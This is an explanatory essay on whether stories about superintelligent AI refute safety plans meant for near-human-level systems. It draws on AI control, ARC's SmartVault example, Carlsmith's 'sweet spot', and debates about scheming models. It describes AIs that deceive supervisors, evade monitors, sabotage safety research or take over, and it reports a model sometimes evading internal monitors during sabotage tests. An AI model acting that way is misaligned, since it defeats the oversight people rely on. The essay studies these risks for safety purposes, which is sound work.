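# Whether failure stories about superhuman AI refute safety plans meant only for earlier systems

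## Safety plans for early powerful AI and the stories told against them

Several well-known plans for making advanced AI safe are meant only for systems that are capable enough to be very useful but not capable enough to overpower humanity, perhaps systems about as capable as a good human researcher. Critics tend to respond with a story about a system that could overpower humanity, and AI safety researchers disagree about whether such a story refutes these plans.

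In a typical exchange, a laboratory proposes to put a roughly human-level model to work on safety research, with people and software closely checking what it does. A critic describes a vastly smarter model that understands every check, tells each supervisor what they hope to hear, and waits to act until nobody can stop it. The laboratory replies that it never meant the plan for such a model.

In the summer of 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced that the company would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Two weeks later Jan Leike, who co-led the project, gave an interview to the 80,000 Hours podcast. The host, Rob Wiblin, imagined a novel told from the point of view of an AI much smarter than the people training it, looking for ways around their tests. Leike interrupted him: "we're not picturing vastly powerful systems". The goal was to align a system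 about as smart as the smartest humans who do alignment research. Wiblin was thinking aloud more than attacking the plan, and he later argued for it himself. Leike went on to say that he did not know how to align something vastly smarter than humans, that he doubted anyone did, and that he did not think his team fundamentally needed to solve that problem.

Replying that a safety plan was never meant for superhuman models may be a fair correction or an evasion. An engineer who rates a bridge for ten tonnes has made no mistake if it collapses under forty. The case is different if forty-tonne lorries are already on the road and nobody at the bridge can turn them back. We therefore need to ask what a story about a superhuman model shows about a plan that excludes such models, and what the plan's authors still have to show after excluding them.

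### The basic terms

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Scheming is a more worrying case, in which the AI deliberately hides misaligned aims from its developers while pursuing them. Leike described the difficulty as telling a system that truly wants to help from one that only pretends to, when both look the same while anyone is watching.

Early transformative AI means the first systems, roughly at human level, that can dramatically speed up research or the economy. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. OpenAI said in a footnote to its announcement that it chose "superintelligence" over the more common "artificial general intelligence" to stress a much higher level of capability.

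A failure story is a step-by-step account of how an AI system built or used under a given plan could lead to serious harm. A story that meets every condition the plan's authors set and still ends in failure is a counterexample. The capability window, or just the window, is the range of capability within which the authors claim the plan works. At its lower edge, AI systems become useful enough for the plan's purpose. Above its upper edge, the authors no longer claim that the plan keeps those systems safe. In these terms, the laboratory in the exchange says that the critic's story takes place above the upper edge and so cannot be a counterexample.

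### Control, bootstrapping and handoff

Three approaches come up constantly in this dispute, and they differ in which systems they suit and in what they hope to hand on.

AI control covers safety measures that aim to prevent catastrophe even if the AI is misaligned and works against them. A laboratory can therefore use a model without first establishing that it is trustworthy. Redwood Research, a non-profit that does much of this work, argued in January 2024 that laboratories could meet its standard for "early transformatively useful AIs" without any fundamental research breakthrough. Proponents hope control will yield useful work, including safety research, from AI systems that nobody yet trusts. Even they are unsure how capable a model can be before control stops working. Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent, replied to *The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025) that control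 techniques probably reduce risk for "moderately superintelligent" models too, "whatever that means".

Bootstrapping uses each generation of AI to help make the next, more capable one safe. In Leike's version, humans align a system about as smart as themselves, that system works out how to align a somewhat smarter successor, and the process repeats until it reaches superintelligence. At each step, developers need to make enough progress to be confident that the next system is aligned enough to do alignment research. Humans therefore have to do only about the first step themselves, although the plan extends far beyond human-level AI.

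Handoff means passing responsibility for safety work from humans to AI systems judged trustworthy enough to do it. Ryan Greenblatt, who calls it deference, described a detailed version in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026). In his version, the AIs do virtually all the work of developing aligned successors, manage outside risks such as rival AI projects, and make the strategic decisions. Greenblatt would hand over to AIs only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research and strategy, partly because he expects weaker systems to be less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. He hopes these AIs would improve their own alignment and judgement and pass both on to their successors, while humans keep the power to correct them. He is fairly confident that some self-improving process of this kind exists, but much less sure how hard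 it is to get one started.

Control and handoff are in a sense opposites, since under full handoff a scheming AI would leave its developers in serious trouble. Greenblatt describes a spectrum between them, where a laboratory could trust its AIs with some tasks and keep others under control. He expects this to matter well before full handoff. He also says control becomes infeasible once systems are capable enough, which is one reason he wants a handoff plan.

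### How plans came to state their limits

Around 2021, some prominent alignment researchers were working to a much stricter standard. Paul Christiano and others studied how to elicit latent knowledge, meaning how to get an AI to report what it knows even where humans cannot check the answer. They wanted methods that would hold in the worst case, so one person would propose a method and another would look for any plausible story in which it failed. Because they had excluded no cases, a story about a vastly superhuman model was a valid objection.

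In 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that most of the field was missing the hard part of alignment. He went through several proposals in imaginary dialogues with the people behind them, warning that he was probably misrepresenting some of them. He asked how each would handle a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in which capabilities generalise far beyond training and alignment does not. He raised two difficulties with eliciting latent knowledge. First, the AI's new abilities might not come from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network step by step during training, in which case developers could not easily use gradient descent to remove the bad behaviour. Second, the tool that reports on the AI's concepts might become unable to read them just when developers most need the report. In his view, the proposal assumed that capability would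 climb slowly and steadily, which rules out the sudden jump he was worried about.

Soares's answer to Eric Drexler bears even more directly on this question. Drexler wanted to divide AI into narrow services, none of them a dangerous agent, which amounts to a plan for staying below an upper limit on capability. Soares replied that either the services would be too weak to matter or one of them would contain a full alignment problem. He added that somebody else's undivided system would end the world before the services could save it. This last objection would apply even if Drexler's services all behaved perfectly, so it doesn't depend on a superhuman model fooling the plan's own supervisors.

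In July 2023, OpenAI announced a plan centred on a human-level automated researcher. A new team would train it using other AI systems to help judge its work, and search its behaviour and internals for problems. The team would then test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the checks caught them. In the podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023), Leike said that aligning systems significantly smarter than humans was still a wide-open research problem. Yet OpenAI had also set the goal of solving the core technical challenges of *superintelligence* alignment within four years, while admitting that success was not guaranteed. Critics who tested the plan against a superintelligence were therefore judging it by its own stated goal, which probably explains some of the misunderstanding that followed.

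The team lasted less than a year before OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after Leike and his co-lead Ilya Sutskever had left, and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. The company had promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Half a dozen unnamed sources told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never got anything close to that and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to his questions, and one source said that nobody had ever settled how to calculate the 20%. The team did publish one paper, in December 2023, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. The episode is some evidence that a laboratory can announce such a plan and then fail to provide the resources for it, but it is not evidence about whether a human-level alignment researcher would have worked,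 because nobody built one.

From 2024 on, researchers said more explicitly that their safety plans covered only a limited range of systems, starting with Redwood Research's claim about early transformatively useful systems. In January 2025 Wentworth called it "a very common refrain" among control researchers that they did not expect their methods to generalise to superintelligence. This was a central complaint of his, because he thinks most of the danger comes from later systems. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described this range of capability more favourably, as the "sweet spot" in which AIs can do a great deal for safety but cannot yet disempower humanity.

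Some researchers have become much less worried about alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he expects current strategies to be enough, and that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The article itself argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved and that many more lie just ahead. People looking at the same current models evidently disagree widely about what those models imply for stronger ones.

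### Capability as a single line

Talking about edges assumes that capability is a single quantity, so that every AI system can be ranked from weak to strong. Carlsmith makes this assumption for simplicity. Wentworth, who disliked much else in the essay, commented that it was obviously an oversimplification but reasonable in a toy model, as long as everyone remembers that the model is a toy.

Real AI systems are strong in some areas and weak in others. In 2023, Leike gave the example of GPT-4, which could remember more facts and speak more languages than any human but could not do arithmetic reliably. The example is dated, but the unevenness still matters for current plans. Greenblatt says any AI that takes over safety work must be able to automate AI research and must also have good judgement on messy conceptual questions, foresight about safety problems, and strategic sense in areas where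 feedback is poor or absent. He thinks some of these abilities could fall behind the others unless somebody works on them specifically.

This makes the phrase "roughly human-level" imprecise. Greenblatt points out that an AI that could learn new things as well as a top human expert would probably be very superhuman in many fields, because it can train on so much more data. Even an AI that only matched top experts in the quality of its thinking might run more than thirty times faster than they do. There may never be a system that is at human level in every ability, so a plan for "roughly human-level" AI has to specify which abilities the term covers.

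Uneven capabilities also make some failure stories harder to dismiss. A model could be good enough at breaking into computers to escape its supervisors, which puts it above the plan's range in that skill, while its judgement about alignment research is still too poor to be useful, which puts it below the range there. A story about a model with one superhuman skill can still fall within the plan's range if a system useful enough for the plan could plausibly have that skill too.

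### The two positions

Defenders of limited plans say that nobody has to supervise a superintelligence now, and that perhaps no human alive could. Developers first have to deal with the next generation of systems, which will have fewer ways to deceive and which people will have a better chance of understanding. If developers can make these systems trustworthy, or contain them well enough to get honest work out of them, they gain far more research labour than humans could supply, and they can use it on the generation after. A story in which a superintelligence defeats the plan describes a use that the plan excluded from the start.

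Critics say the danger lies in the later systems that the plan leaves out. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that there is no visible way for *everyone* to retreat to safe, weak problems, and that the first failure on a really dangerous system is fatal. Critics also warn against counting on AI to stay near human level for long, since AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after a day or so of playing against itself. If AI developers pass through the near-human period that quickly, or leave it with a solution that only looks right, the plan can work as intended and humanity can still permanently lose control.

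## When a failure story counts against a plan with a stated range

### The builder-breaker game

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote down unusually explicit rules for arguing with failure stories. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe their research as a game between a builder and a breaker. A round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
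2. The breaker proposes a test case, a possible world in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder describes what the strategy ought to produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes something bad that it could produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the scenario is implausible, either by asking for details until an inconsistency turns up or by showing that the strategy would produce the right thing after all.

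If the builder wins, the breaker has to find another test case, and if the breaker wins, the builder has to find another strategy. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a later essay about the game, treats it as a way of dividing up work, where both players want a sound plan and each watches for a different kind of mistake.

The game needs a rule about which stories to allow, since anyone can say "and then the AI kills everyone". Christiano counts a story as plausible if he sees no contradiction between it and what he knows about the world, and he checks by adding detail. In one of his own stories, an AI predicted the world by simulating it atom by atom. When he filled in the details, he noticed that the AI would have to simulate the computer it was running on, which is impossible, so he rejected the story. He then found a more complicated version that seemed consistent, in which the AI takes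 some shortcuts but still thinks in concepts alien to humans, so he went back to treating the training strategy as broken.

Likelihood hardly matters under this rule. Christiano and colleagues say their main test case is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible, so their strategy has to cope with it however improbable it is. The rule also leaves a lot to judgement. A commenter pointed out to Christiano that for any algorithm, one can tell a story in which the designers overlook some circumstance, the model learns a habit that fails in it, and disaster follows. Christiano replied that he starts from roughly that story and then asks what about the habit and the circumstance gets people killed. He agreed that deciding when a story is detailed enough takes discretion.

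He does reject some stories because the model in them is too weak. He sees no need to solve alignment for models that cannot speak a natural language or roughly understand what humans want. His stories therefore require a minimum level of capability but set no maximum. ARC wanted strategies that would work however large the models became and whatever they learned in training.

ARC's main reason was the fear that a strategy that works for human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, before anyone could develop a new one. For example, a method that depends on AI being unable to outsmart humans could fail very quickly once AI becomes superhuman in a few key areas, possibly with little warning. Christiano and colleagues did not claim that everyone has to work this way, and they said in a footnote that their method may not be necessary for aligning powerful AI. They also described the hope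 behind most limited plans, that weaker AIs can help humanity reach a safer position. ARC's "plan A" was to find a solution that did not depend on this hope.

### The SmartVault

ARC's main example shows why it matters whether a strategy states a limit on how capable an AI it is meant for. An AI runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The AI considers many sequences of actions, uses a learned predictor to predict what the camera would show after each one, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to human judges. Many of the sequences are too complicated for the judges to follow, so they can judge only by the video. On video, swapping the diamond for a convincing fake can look just as good as stopping a thief.

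But the predictor must in some sense have represented the swap, or it could not have predicted the video. ARC wanted to train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions about what the predictor has inferred, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

The builder first proposes training the reporter on cases that people can judge. In these cases, a weak AI runs the vault. If it tampers with a sensor, it does so clumsily enough that people will notice and can label every answer correctly. The builder hopes that the reporter will stay honest when a stronger AI takes over.

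The breaker then supposes that the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets, webs of variables connected by probabilities, but with different variables. The predictor might track what is at each point in space, while a person only thinks of the diamond as being in the vault or in a robber's bag. The builder wants training to produce a "direct translator", a reporter that looks up the relevant points and converts them into the person's terms. The breaker instead describes a "human simulator", a reporter that works out what a person would believe after seeing the same video and actions, and answers with that.

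While the weak AI is in charge, people understand everything that happens and so believe what is true. Both reporters therefore give the same answers, and training cannot distinguish them. If anything, a labelling mistake would favour the simulator, which copies the mistake. Once the stronger AI finds a plan that people cannot follow, the translator reports that the diamond was stolen, while the simulator says that it is safe. Christiano and colleagues did not know which reporter training would find, and that was enough for them to keep looking for a better strategy.

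In later rounds the builder improves the training data, and the breaker keeps winning by supposing that the AI knows more. The builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool colleagues, and then label the answers. The breaker imagines a reporter that simulates an extremely thorough observer, who would catch any trick a human could devise but miss one that relied on a transistor quirk no human knows about. The builder then uses AI assistants to teach people more, and the breaker replies that the vault's AI may still know things that would take far too much computing power to teach.

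Suppose the builder had said at the start that the reporter would be used only while the weak AI runs the vault and people can follow every plan. Even if the breaker is right that training produces the human simulator, the simulator would still answer correctly every time, because none of those plans would fool a person. The story refutes the unrestricted scheme but not the restricted one.

This restriction makes the reporter much less useful. If people can already follow every plan, they learn nothing from the reporter that they could not find out for themselves. It might save them work by answering thousands of routine questions, but it no longer does what ARC wanted it for. A builder can protect almost any scheme from failure stories by restricting it to AI too weak to matter, so whether the range contains anything useful is a separate question.

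The breaker's story still helps a builder who accepts the limit, because it shows that the scheme stops working when people can no longer follow the AI's plans. Christiano and colleagues similarly thought their own research would help people judge how far to trust methods designed for weaker AI. They also warned that real systems might not fail at the same point as simple examples. In their caricature, a method that works up to a billion parameters in a tidy example might keep working up to a trillion in a messy real system, where most of the parameters don't belong to one unified model of the world.

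### What a counterexample has to satisfy

The safety claim in a limited plan has roughly this form. For every model M whose capability c(M) lies between a lower edge L and an upper edge U:

if L ≤ c(M) ≤ U and conditions K hold, then M causes no catastrophe.

To refute this, a critic needs one model for which L ≤ c(M) ≤ U, K holds, and a catastrophe follows anyway. A story about a model above U doesn't meet the first condition, however convincing it is. It can still be a useful hint, because a weaker model might be able to do the same thing. The critic can check by retelling the story with a model below U and seeing whether it still makes sense. The SmartVault story fails this test because it needs an AI whose plans people cannot follow.

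The conditions K matter as much as the edges of the range. K might require that people review every action or that the developer's computers be secure. Suppose a tired labeller misses one of the clumsy weak AI's tricks. The reporter learns from the wrong label and later calls an empty vault safe. If the builder promised only that the AI would be weak, this is a counterexample. If the builder also made correct labelling of every case a condition, the story violates K, and the question becomes whether anyone can meet that condition.

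*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states its plan's five assumptions in advance, with the evidence for each and its consequences for the plan. One is that capability will not make large, sudden jumps while computing power and research effort grow continuously. A story that depends on an overnight leap therefore violates a stated assumption, although it may also persuade us that the assumption is risky to rely on. Another assumption is that AI will keep improving after it matches the most capable humans, so we could hardly defend the plan against stories about superhuman AI by saying that such AI will never exist.

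*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* has the breaker look for cases that fit all the builder's assumptions and still end badly, and for plausible cases that cast doubt on an assumption. Its author thinks the game also works when the builder promises only a low probability of disaster. The builder then has to state assumptions that make a given counterexample unlikely, and the breaker can answer that many similar counterexamples are together too likely to ignore.

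One commenter on the essay thought the game pushed researchers to work around one speculative danger after another until they were exploring a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space". He would rather run experiments to find out when the danger is real. The author replied that a builder is free to make that argument, and that any bias probably comes from how people play. The commenter's objection seems stronger when a plan only covers systems up to a stated limit. Developers can run experiments on models within or near that range long before they could run any on a superintelligence, so they have less reason to rely on stories alone to decide whether a danger is real.

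### Three claims in one plan

So far we have looked only at the in-window claim, that the plan keeps AI safe between the two edges. People who propose limited plans usually want more than a few safe years with useful AI. They also make an exit claim, that what they achieve inside the window will be enough for what comes after it. And they make a stopping claim, that developers will notice the upper edge and not pass it unprepared. A failure story can refute one of these claims without affecting another.

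A failure story counts against the in-window claim only if the plan fails on a system within its stated range, just as a bridge's collapse counts against its weight limit only if the load was within the limit. On Christmas Day 2015, a truck brought down an iron bridge in Paoli, Indiana, that had a posted limit of six tons. Chan (2015), in *Historic Indiana Bridge Collapses Under Semitrailer Weight*, reported that the load was nearly six times that. According to WFIU and WTIU's *Truck Driver Who Caused Paoli Bridge Collapse Pleads Guilty* (2019), the driver admitted reckless driving and disregarding an official traffic control device, among other charges. To show that the six-ton limit was wrong, the bridge would have had to collapse under something like a five-ton van.

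The accident shows two ways that relying on a sign can fail. The Dubois County Free Press' *Truck driver disregards signs, destroys iron bridge in Paoli* reports that the driver told police she knew about the limit but did not know how many pounds six tons was. She was also uncomfortable backing up the trailer, so she went ahead. AI developers might likewise know that a limit exists without being able to tell whether a new model exceeds it, or they might find it too awkward to turn back.

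If the town had planned to use the old bridge to carry parts for a stronger one, the plan would fail if the new girders weighed ten tons each, even if the bridge held and every driver obeyed the sign. In stories against the exit claim, the developers likewise succeed inside the window and fail later. In *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, the leading developer builds an AI that is not quite powerful enough to kill everyone and successfully aligns it. The danger it describes is a misstep at the end, like building the first engine-driven vehicle without brakes. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, the early AI's work fails to solve the alignment of superintelligence, and the researcher's test for real progress does not measure what the researcher thinks it does. If the point of the plan was to prepare for superintelligence, the developers in these stories cannot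 defend it by saying it was only meant for earlier systems.

The SmartVault can fail in the same ways. Its owners could refuse to run any plan that people cannot follow. Christiano and colleagues considered this, but worried that incomprehensible plans might be very effective, giving someone a strong incentive to use them anyway. The owners might also cross the limit without noticing. If their reporter is a human simulator, it will keep giving reassuring answers after the plans become too clever for people, so the owners would have to notice for themselves that they had stopped understanding the plans.

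A laboratory can answer critics who say its plan fails within its stated range by replying that it never meant the plan for a superhuman model. But that reply doesn't explain why the laboratory built such a model, or what it had ready when it did.

### Reasons for assuming the worst

Critics often defend extreme failure stories by saying that safety work should assume the worst. Buck Shlegeris argued in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that people have several different reasons for saying this and tend to confuse them, as he had just done himself. His later work on control depends on a capability limit, and only some of those reasons apply to a plan with such a limit.

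The most serious problem is that the AI may be working against you. If ten smart people look for hidden traps in a misaligned AI's proposals, the AI will probably find one that they miss. Even if very few possible actions are disastrous, the AI is searching for them. This problem also applies within the plan's stated range. But Shlegeris accepts one kind of answer, that the harmful actions are too hard for the AI to find, and the upper limit of that range is a claim of this kind. Someone defending a limited plan should assume that the model wants to do harm and will pick the best strategy it can find, but need not assume that it can find every possible strategy.

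Training is different, because the procedure that adjusts a network is not aimed at producing a dangerous model. Shlegeris says that if half of the models it might find were aligned, we would have a 50% chance of surviving. With or without a ceiling, the risk depends on how common the bad models are, and a story about one possible bad model does not show that.

Another reason is generality. Cryptographers assume that somebody reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a method that works under that assumption also works in every other case. ARC refuses to set a ceiling largely for this reason. A builder who states an upper limit has openly given up on covering every level of capability, so a critic cannot appeal to generality to justify counting failures above that limit. The builder may still want generality in other respects, such as a method that works without any tools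 for reading a model's internals.

Shlegeris also discusses where researchers can do the most good. If humanity's chance of success, p, is a logistic function (an S-shaped curve) of how far progress on alignment exceeds the difficulty of the problem, then a little extra progress changes the chance in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same progress helps about 25 times as much at 50%. People who think disaster unlikely should therefore concentrate on situations somewhat worse than they expect. That might be a good reason to study superintelligence, but it isn't evidence that a plan for human-level AI will fail. Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, suggested separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to focus on the worlds in which they do.

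A plan can also fail for reasons that have little to do with how capable the AI is. A terrorist might join the team that labels the training data and poison it. Shlegeris thinks this unlikely, but he guesses that there are a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each had a 1% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 63%. Limiting the plan to AIs below some level of capability rules out few of these scenarios. Shlegeris also mentions, crediting Ryan Greenblatt, that people are generally too optimistic about their plans, which presumably includes their guesses about how capable an AI can be before the plan stops working.

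### Ranges chosen after the objection

Some critics think no safety argument should rest on a limit on the AI's capabilities. Yudkowsky, in *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), asks developers to imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If the AI would then do harm, he wants them to treat this as a bug, even if they are sure it will never have such power. He compares it to NASA discovering that its software will blow up a rocket when four planets line up. The engineers would fix the software even if that alignment were a hundred years away. He does allow developers to base precautions on an estimate of what the AI can do, but under this test these are only a second line of defence, in case the attempt to build a harmless AI fails.

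Any plan for getting work out of a possibly misaligned AI fails this test by design. That seems a fair criticism if developers know how to build a harmless AI instead. NASA's engineers know how to fix their software, but people want to use untrusted models because nobody can yet tell whether those models are trustworthy. If nobody knew how to fix the rocket, it might be reasonable to fly it until shortly before the planets lined up. But astronomers can date a planetary alignment centuries ahead, and nobody can predict nearly as precisely when a model will pass the upper end of the plan's range. Yudkowsky has good reason to doubt that developers can be extremely confident about the limits of an advanced AI.

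A critic's best reply is to accept that a plan may have an upper limit and ask when the builder chose this one. If the critic describes a failure, the builder can say that the plan was only for weaker models. If the critic then finds a story about a weaker model, the builder can lower the limit again. Each answer is logically fine, but if the builder can keep doing this indefinitely, no story could ever have counted against the plan. A builder who says only "roughly human-level" has the same protection from the start, because critics can't tell whether their stories fall inside the range. Critics can fairly ask the builder to state the plan's limits and conditions in advance, in terms that someone could check.

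A plan's range can be stated exactly, at least in theory. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* gives the example of quantilizers, a design for AI that deliberately limits how hard it optimises. A quantilizer ranks a collection of ordinary actions by how well they serve its goal, then picks at random from, say, the top 1% instead of always taking the best. Any given disastrous action is then at most a hundred times likelier than in the ordinary collection. This guarantee weakens as the top fraction shrinks, and the designers can calculate by how much. The essay praises the theory for rigorously defining "too much optimization" and avoiding it. Nobody has an equally exact definition of the capability at which an AI doing research becomes too dangerous to supervise.

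Changing the range after an objection can be legitimate. Similarly, when failure stories have ruled out every algorithm he can think of, Christiano sometimes adds an assumption about the world that would make alignment possible, then discards the stories that violate it. He states the assumption so that others can dispute it. A builder who lowers the range's upper limit should also state the change, and accept that the result is a new plan that needs its own defence.

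Lowering the upper limit of a plan's range makes it easier to argue that the plan works within that range, but usually makes the rest of the plan harder to defend. Weaker AI contributes less research, so it is harder to show that developers will have achieved enough by the time they reach the limit. They also have to stop sooner, with more of the benefits still ahead of them. Changing the range therefore answers only critics who argue that the plan fails within it. Critics can instead accept whatever range the builder chooses and ask what developers will have achieved by the end of it and how they will know to stop.

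## Where the capability window begins and ends, and whether it exists

### Carlsmith's sweet spot

Carlsmith sets two conditions for the range of capability he calls the sweet spot. First, the most advanced AIs must be capable enough to radically improve humanity's ability to deal with AI risk, if people can get them to use that capability. Second, disempowering humanity must not be an option for them, given the countermeasures people have taken. He specifies in a footnote that it is an option only if an attempt would have a non-trivial chance of success.

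The lower edge of the window depends on what people want from the AI. Carlsmith considers three kinds of improvement: learning to develop more capable AI safely, tracking and forecasting how dangerous it is, and holding back development when necessary. He suggests that AIs might be able to help with coordination, for example by finding deals that rivals would accept, before they can do alignment research. If so, a plan that only needs help with a treaty could start with weaker AI than one that needs a new theory of alignment.

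The upper edge of the window depends on the world as well as the model. An AI that could take over a world full of insecure software might have no chance in one with better security. We can write the upper edge as U(D), where D is humanity's countermeasures, and U(D) rises as those countermeasures improve. A window exists only if the lower edge, L, is below U(D).

AIs inside the window could do some of this work. Carlsmith suggests they could prove mathematically that important software is secure, watch for rogue AIs, build tools that detect manipulation, and help develop cheap tests for engineered diseases. Safe AIs competing in the economy would also leave less money and influence for a rogue AI to gain, though he doubts safety efforts should focus on that.

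Cybersecurity already offers a small example. In November 2026, Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reported that researchers had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes. Once users install the fixes, an attacker with the same skill has 81 fewer flaws to exploit. But the model also helped researchers write working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Finding a flaw raises the window's upper edge only after someone fixes it. Until then, a rogue AI could exploit it too.

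What a model can do also depends on its target. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems in tests by the security firm Irregular. But no model successfully attacked a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. These results are good news about the best defences, but a rogue AI could choose weaker targets, since most real computers are not fully protected.

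The window's upper edge can also move back down. Carlsmith worries that people who delegate more to AIs may come to depend on them and understand less of what is going on. A model that posed no threat while it answered questions might pose one after a company lets it run the company's servers.

### Above the upper edge

Carlsmith calls the range above the sweet spot the "spicy zone". AIs there could disempower humanity, and people rely on them to choose not to. He doesn't completely rule out keeping even a superintelligence unable to do so, but he expects this to fail, partly because people would need superhuman oversight to catch superhuman strategies. AIs in the spicy zone can still help with safety, but only if developers have already learned enough about shaping AI motives to trust them, and keep learning as the AIs improve.

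Some parts of this zone are much more dangerous than others. Just above the upper edge, a takeover might require many AIs to cooperate on a plan that could easily fail. Much higher up, a single AI might have dozens of easy ways to take over. Carlsmith points out that an AI with many options needs scruples that rule out all of them, and that an AI almost certain to succeed might act on even a weak desire for power. He thinks arguments about AI risk too often go straight to this extreme.

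Many failure stories about superintelligence describe an AI that wins effortlessly. We can learn little from them about an AI that has just crossed the upper edge of the capability window, has a single risky route to power, and doesn't much want to take it. Crossing the edge by a small margin might not be fatal, but developers can then no longer argue that the AI is unable to take power. They have to argue that it won't, which requires a different kind of evidence.

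OpenAI already relies on both kinds of protection against hacking by its own models. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes monitors that can stop GPT-6 Astra if it does something unauthorised, but adds that they "cannot replace good alignment" as capabilities increase. OpenAI hopes to align future models so well that the monitors never have to step in. This passage concerns severe cyber harm, which could fall far short of disempowering humanity. Still, anyone proposing a limited plan should say which dangerous acts the AI cannot carry out and which it is merely unlikely to attempt.

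### How far control's advocates think it reaches

Researchers have described the range of AI control in several ways. Redwood Research's original claim covered early transformatively useful AIs. Greenblatt thinks purely black-box control, which doesn't use a model's internals, is very unlikely to work all the way up to superintelligence. He sees other plausible routes to safety at that level, including alignment and methods that do use the internals, and would want developers to wait until one of them justifies confidence. Shlegeris extends the range somewhat higher than the original claim, saying that control probably reduces the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models.

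These statements are compatible if control gets gradually less effective as models improve. A seat belt reduces the risk of dying in a crash at 150 kilometres an hour, but the crash is still very dangerous. Similarly, control might reduce the risk from a moderately superintelligent model but leave it far too high. Shlegeris's remark therefore doesn't extend the in-window claim that the plan keeps AI safe.

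A range that ends at "moderately superintelligent" is too vague for critics to check, as is one described as "roughly human-level". For example, it is unclear whether the range covers a model that is somewhat better than any human at persuasion and talks an employee into switching off a safeguard. A laboratory that wants to use control also needs to know which models it must not trust to these methods.

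Whether a model is "superintelligent" is a poor measure of how hard it is to control. One AI might design a computer chip too intricate for any human to design, while engineers could still test whether the chip works. Another might be no better than a good human manager but have free access to a company's systems. The second AI could be much harder to keep safe.

Carlsmith avoids this problem by defining the upper edge in terms of what the AI could achieve, but this makes part of the in-window claim true by definition. If the window includes only AIs that have no realistic way to disempower humanity, a story in which an AI inside it probably does so contradicts itself. The dispute then becomes whether a particular model is inside the window. The plan also has to address lesser disasters, such as an AI that can't take over but quietly ruins the safety research it is assigned.

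It might be more useful to tie the range to a test. For example, a developer could say that a monitor is adequate only for models that fail to evade it when told to try. Critics could check a range stated this way, unlike one that depends on words such as "early" or "moderately". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain acts of sabotage. A plan that relied on those monitors alone and defined its range by this test would already exclude Astra. OpenAI doesn't rely on them alone, and it found Astra less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions overall.

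In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Wentworth argued that the AI a company can handle in practice may be far less capable than the AI it could handle if it did everything right. He thinks that no company of more than about ten people has ever done everything right in a new field. He added that different companies will have different limits, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he knew about these complications and had chosen a simpler model. That model is reasonable for explaining the idea, but a laboratory defending an actual plan should use the limit of what its own staff can handle in practice.

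### The view that there is no window

Some people think that stating the range more carefully won't help, because the range is empty. Carlsmith calls this the "no sweet spot view". It holds that any AI capable enough to radically improve humanity's position can already disempower humanity, even given our countermeasures. He notes, crediting Owen Cotton-Barratt, that AI might even become able to take over before it can help that much.

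On a related view, humans must make radical progress on alignment before AI labour becomes safe and useful. Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, say that plans to use AI to align AI contain an "ordering error", because people need alignment before they can safely use the AIs meant to provide it. Carlsmith also cites a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that Soares and Yudkowsky, as of early 2024, thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human minds first, for example by uploading them to computers, and leave alignment to the resulting smarter humans.

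One reason to think no window exists is that safety research and takeover seem to require many of the same abilities. An AI that can work out how to align its successors can probably also understand training, predict how oversight will fail, and carry out long projects with little help. If it is misaligned, it could use these abilities against the people overseeing it. Soares similarly objects that Drexler's narrow AI services would be either too weak to matter or dangerous in themselves.

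An AI may also need a lot of power to be useful. Carlsmith's version of the objection concerns AIs "capable and empowered enough" to help. To replace a large team of researchers, a laboratory might have to run thousands of copies, give them huge amounts of computing power, and let them experiment on new models. This would give the AIs opportunities they would not have as advisers.

On the other side, doing good research is a different task from defeating everyone who would oppose a takeover. A safety researcher succeeds by producing an idea that works, while an AI attempting a takeover has to get past its developer, then governments, and perhaps other AIs, and at least some of them will be watching for an attempt. The abilities overlap, but it would be surprising if every AI good enough for the research were also able to take over. People can also make a takeover harder by improving their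 defences, and they can often get research out of an AI without giving it everything it asks for.

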